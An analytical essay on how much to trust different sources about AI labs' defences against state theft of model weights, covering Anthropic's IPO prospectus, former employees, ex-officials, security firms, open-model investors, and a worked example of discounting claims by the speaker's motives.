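A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, deserves more trust than an interview in one respect, because under American law investors can sue if it contains false statements or leaves out important facts. But that risk of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so a general warning that hackers might steal something is nearly meaningless.

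Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor guide to danger, though, because the risk section of the quantum computing company Quantinuum has 50,400 words.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought such documents were mostly repetitive boilerplate but that "the parts that count still count". He also thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger of AI quite a lot to sound as much like a normal company as possible. So its lawyers had reason to mention every risk, but the people selling the shares had reason to make each one sound routine.

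The most useful sentences describe things that have already happened. For example, Constantin quotes one about job seekers with false identities from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent this, and a false statement could have led to lawsuits.

The sentence doesn't establish who the applicants were. North Korean workers have taken many remote jobs at American companies under false names, often just to earn wages for the regime, so some of Anthropic's fake applicants may have had no interest in Claude. The filing's warning about pressure on existing staff is even weaker evidence, because it describes what might happen and applies to almost any lab.

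The prospectus is also modest evidence that Anthropic knew of no state theft of its weights when it went public. If it had known of one, presenting theft only as a possibility would have been legally dangerous, and disclosing the theft would have made headlines. No such news had appeared by early December. This evidence can't rule out a theft that nobody noticed.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Its own policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at that stage. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to reach that stage whether or not the security is ready.

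### What people who have left can still tell us

Former staff no longer need their employer's approval, though they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and some keep their shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Jeffrey Ladish had left about two years before his talk, and anyone who left Anthropic in March 2026 would have missed the hardening effort that began in April. Coxon's knowledge was only weeks old when he spoke about spies, which is one reason to take him seriously.

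People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of staff. Suppose 500 people know a lab's security well, and 25 of them think it is terrible. If ten of those 25 quit and give interviews while the 475 who don't think so stay silent, the insiders the public hears from will all say it's terrible. The lab's spokespeople will give the opposite impression, and neither group will tell outsiders what most of the 500 think.

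Coxon says he gave up his equity, which is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he could tell whether the company employed spies.

### Officials who now work with the labs

Some former officials may now see a lab's defences from the inside. Paul Nakasone is on OpenAI's board, and an FBI veteran runs its corporate security. Anthropic has also hired people from the intelligence agencies, and its national security advisory council includes the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, formerly of the CIA, according to Constantin.

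Nakasone and the new security staff are probably among the best-informed people in this debate but among the least free to speak, because they owe secrecy to their old employer and loyalty to their new one. Praise from Nakasone for OpenAI's security would be weak evidence, since board members are expected to praise their company, but if he resigned and criticised it, that would be among the strongest evidence anyone could offer. Anthropic's advisory council is harder to assess. Its members may never look at how the company stores its weights, and a company seeking military contracts has other reasons to want a former senator.

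The Financial Times' article on the hiring cited a person familiar with each company's plans, who may simply have been helping a reporter. But a lab gains when spies and investors read that it has hired from the CIA, and the article appeared the week after Anthropic went public.

These jobs could also affect officials who haven't taken one, because a retired official who hopes to join a lab has a reason to be polite about it. This makes Brianna Rosen's and Anne Neuberger's criticisms a little more persuasive, since both were willing to annoy two of the richest potential employers in the field. But public warnings can attract other clients, and serving officials who warn of foreign theft may want bigger budgets for their agencies.

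### People who study security, and people who sell it

Dan Lahav, a main author of the RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, is chief executive of Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs. Irregular promotes the report on its website as useful to security teams at frontier labs. If those teams conclude that they need much better defences, Irregular should find it easier to win work.

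A security company gains little from saying that protection is impossible or that the labs are already safe, because neither answer gives customers a reason to pay for its services. The most profitable answer is that the labs are vulnerable now but could fix this with several years of investment, which is roughly what the RAND report found. Think tanks that want grants have similar incentives.

That is a reason to check the report carefully, but not evidence that it is wrong. RAND published its 38 methods of attack, its scores and its recommended defences, so an expert who distrusts Lahav can check them for errors. Nobody can check a remark from an unnamed official this way. Lab employees, whose companies would have to pay for most of the defences, also took part in the study.

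Outside researchers have some first-hand knowledge of foreign spies too. China-linked hackers tried to get into the cloud accounts of American AI policy researchers, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The finding comes from Proofpoint, which sells protection against such attacks. It is evidence of interest in people who study AI policy, not of an operation against a lab's weights. But researchers who have interviewed lab staff about the labs' weaknesses may hold notes that a foreign intelligence service would want.

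### Investors who favour open models

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared American AI labs to Swiss cheese because he thought their secrets could easily reach Beijing. He sarcastically called it "obvious" that OpenAI should be nationalised at once, as Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*. Andreessen was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company for publishing less of its research. He argued that people who compare advanced AI to the atomic bomb should want the government to control it, and that if they find this absurd they should stop defending secrecy.

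Andreessen had no visible access to any lab's security systems, so his claim about how easy theft would be was a guess or hearsay. He also has an interest in free models, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, and many start-ups would rather build on a free model than pay OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*, reports that Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, has described China's lead in open models as a problem for America and its allies.

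Two years after Andreessen's remark, a16z went further, arguing in *Ben Horowitz* (2026) that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". Nationality is a poor guide to who is a spy, and few employees of any nationality can access the weights. The claim supports publishing models only if protecting them is hopeless, so the firm has a reason to prefer the view that labs can never protect their weights to the view that they can't do so yet.

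China is also a useful subject for investors in Washington. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said on a podcast that year that officials wanted to damage the tech companies, but that the "exact same person" wanted American AI to succeed when China came up.

In 2024, Elon Musk agreed with Andreessen that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. He was suing OpenAI at the time and owned a rival, xAI, which later promised in its own policy protection only against non-state thieves.

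### When does a motive count against a claim?

A claim can be true even when the speaker has a motive to make it, but it is weaker evidence because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. Suppose someone thinks a lab's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. If the lab would say they were strong 95 percent of the time when they were and 80 percent of the time when they weren't, its saying so should raise her estimate of the chance that they are strong only from 50 to 54 percent.

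Now suppose the lab admits that its defences are weak. If it would do this 60 percent of the time when they were weak but only 2 percent of the time when they were strong, she should be 97 percent sure that they are weak. But a lab that wants a subsidy or rules that restrict its rivals might exaggerate its weakness. If it would claim to be weak 20 percent of the time when its defences were strong, she should be only 75 percent sure. These figures are invented, but they show that an admission is weaker evidence the more the speaker could gain from a false one.

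By this test, Anthropic's statement in August that it couldn't stop the strongest state attackers is among the best evidence available. The company could see its own defences, and it was about to sell shares. It might have gained from exaggerating, but it is hard to believe that a lab able to keep China out would tell its customers that it couldn't. The statement is much weaker evidence about its rivals, since Anthropic has a reason to think they are no better. Matt Knight's defence of OpenAI's security in 2024 is also weaker evidence because, although he knew the facts, he was unlikely to say anything else.

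A claim is also more credible when people with opposite aims agree on it. Andreessen wanted fewer secrets in 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted military-grade secrecy, yet both thought the labs leaked. A shared motive can't explain that agreement, though they may have been repeating the same Silicon Valley gossip. Estimates of security costs can rarely be checked this way, because the people who know enough to make them often hope to do the work or would have to pay for it.
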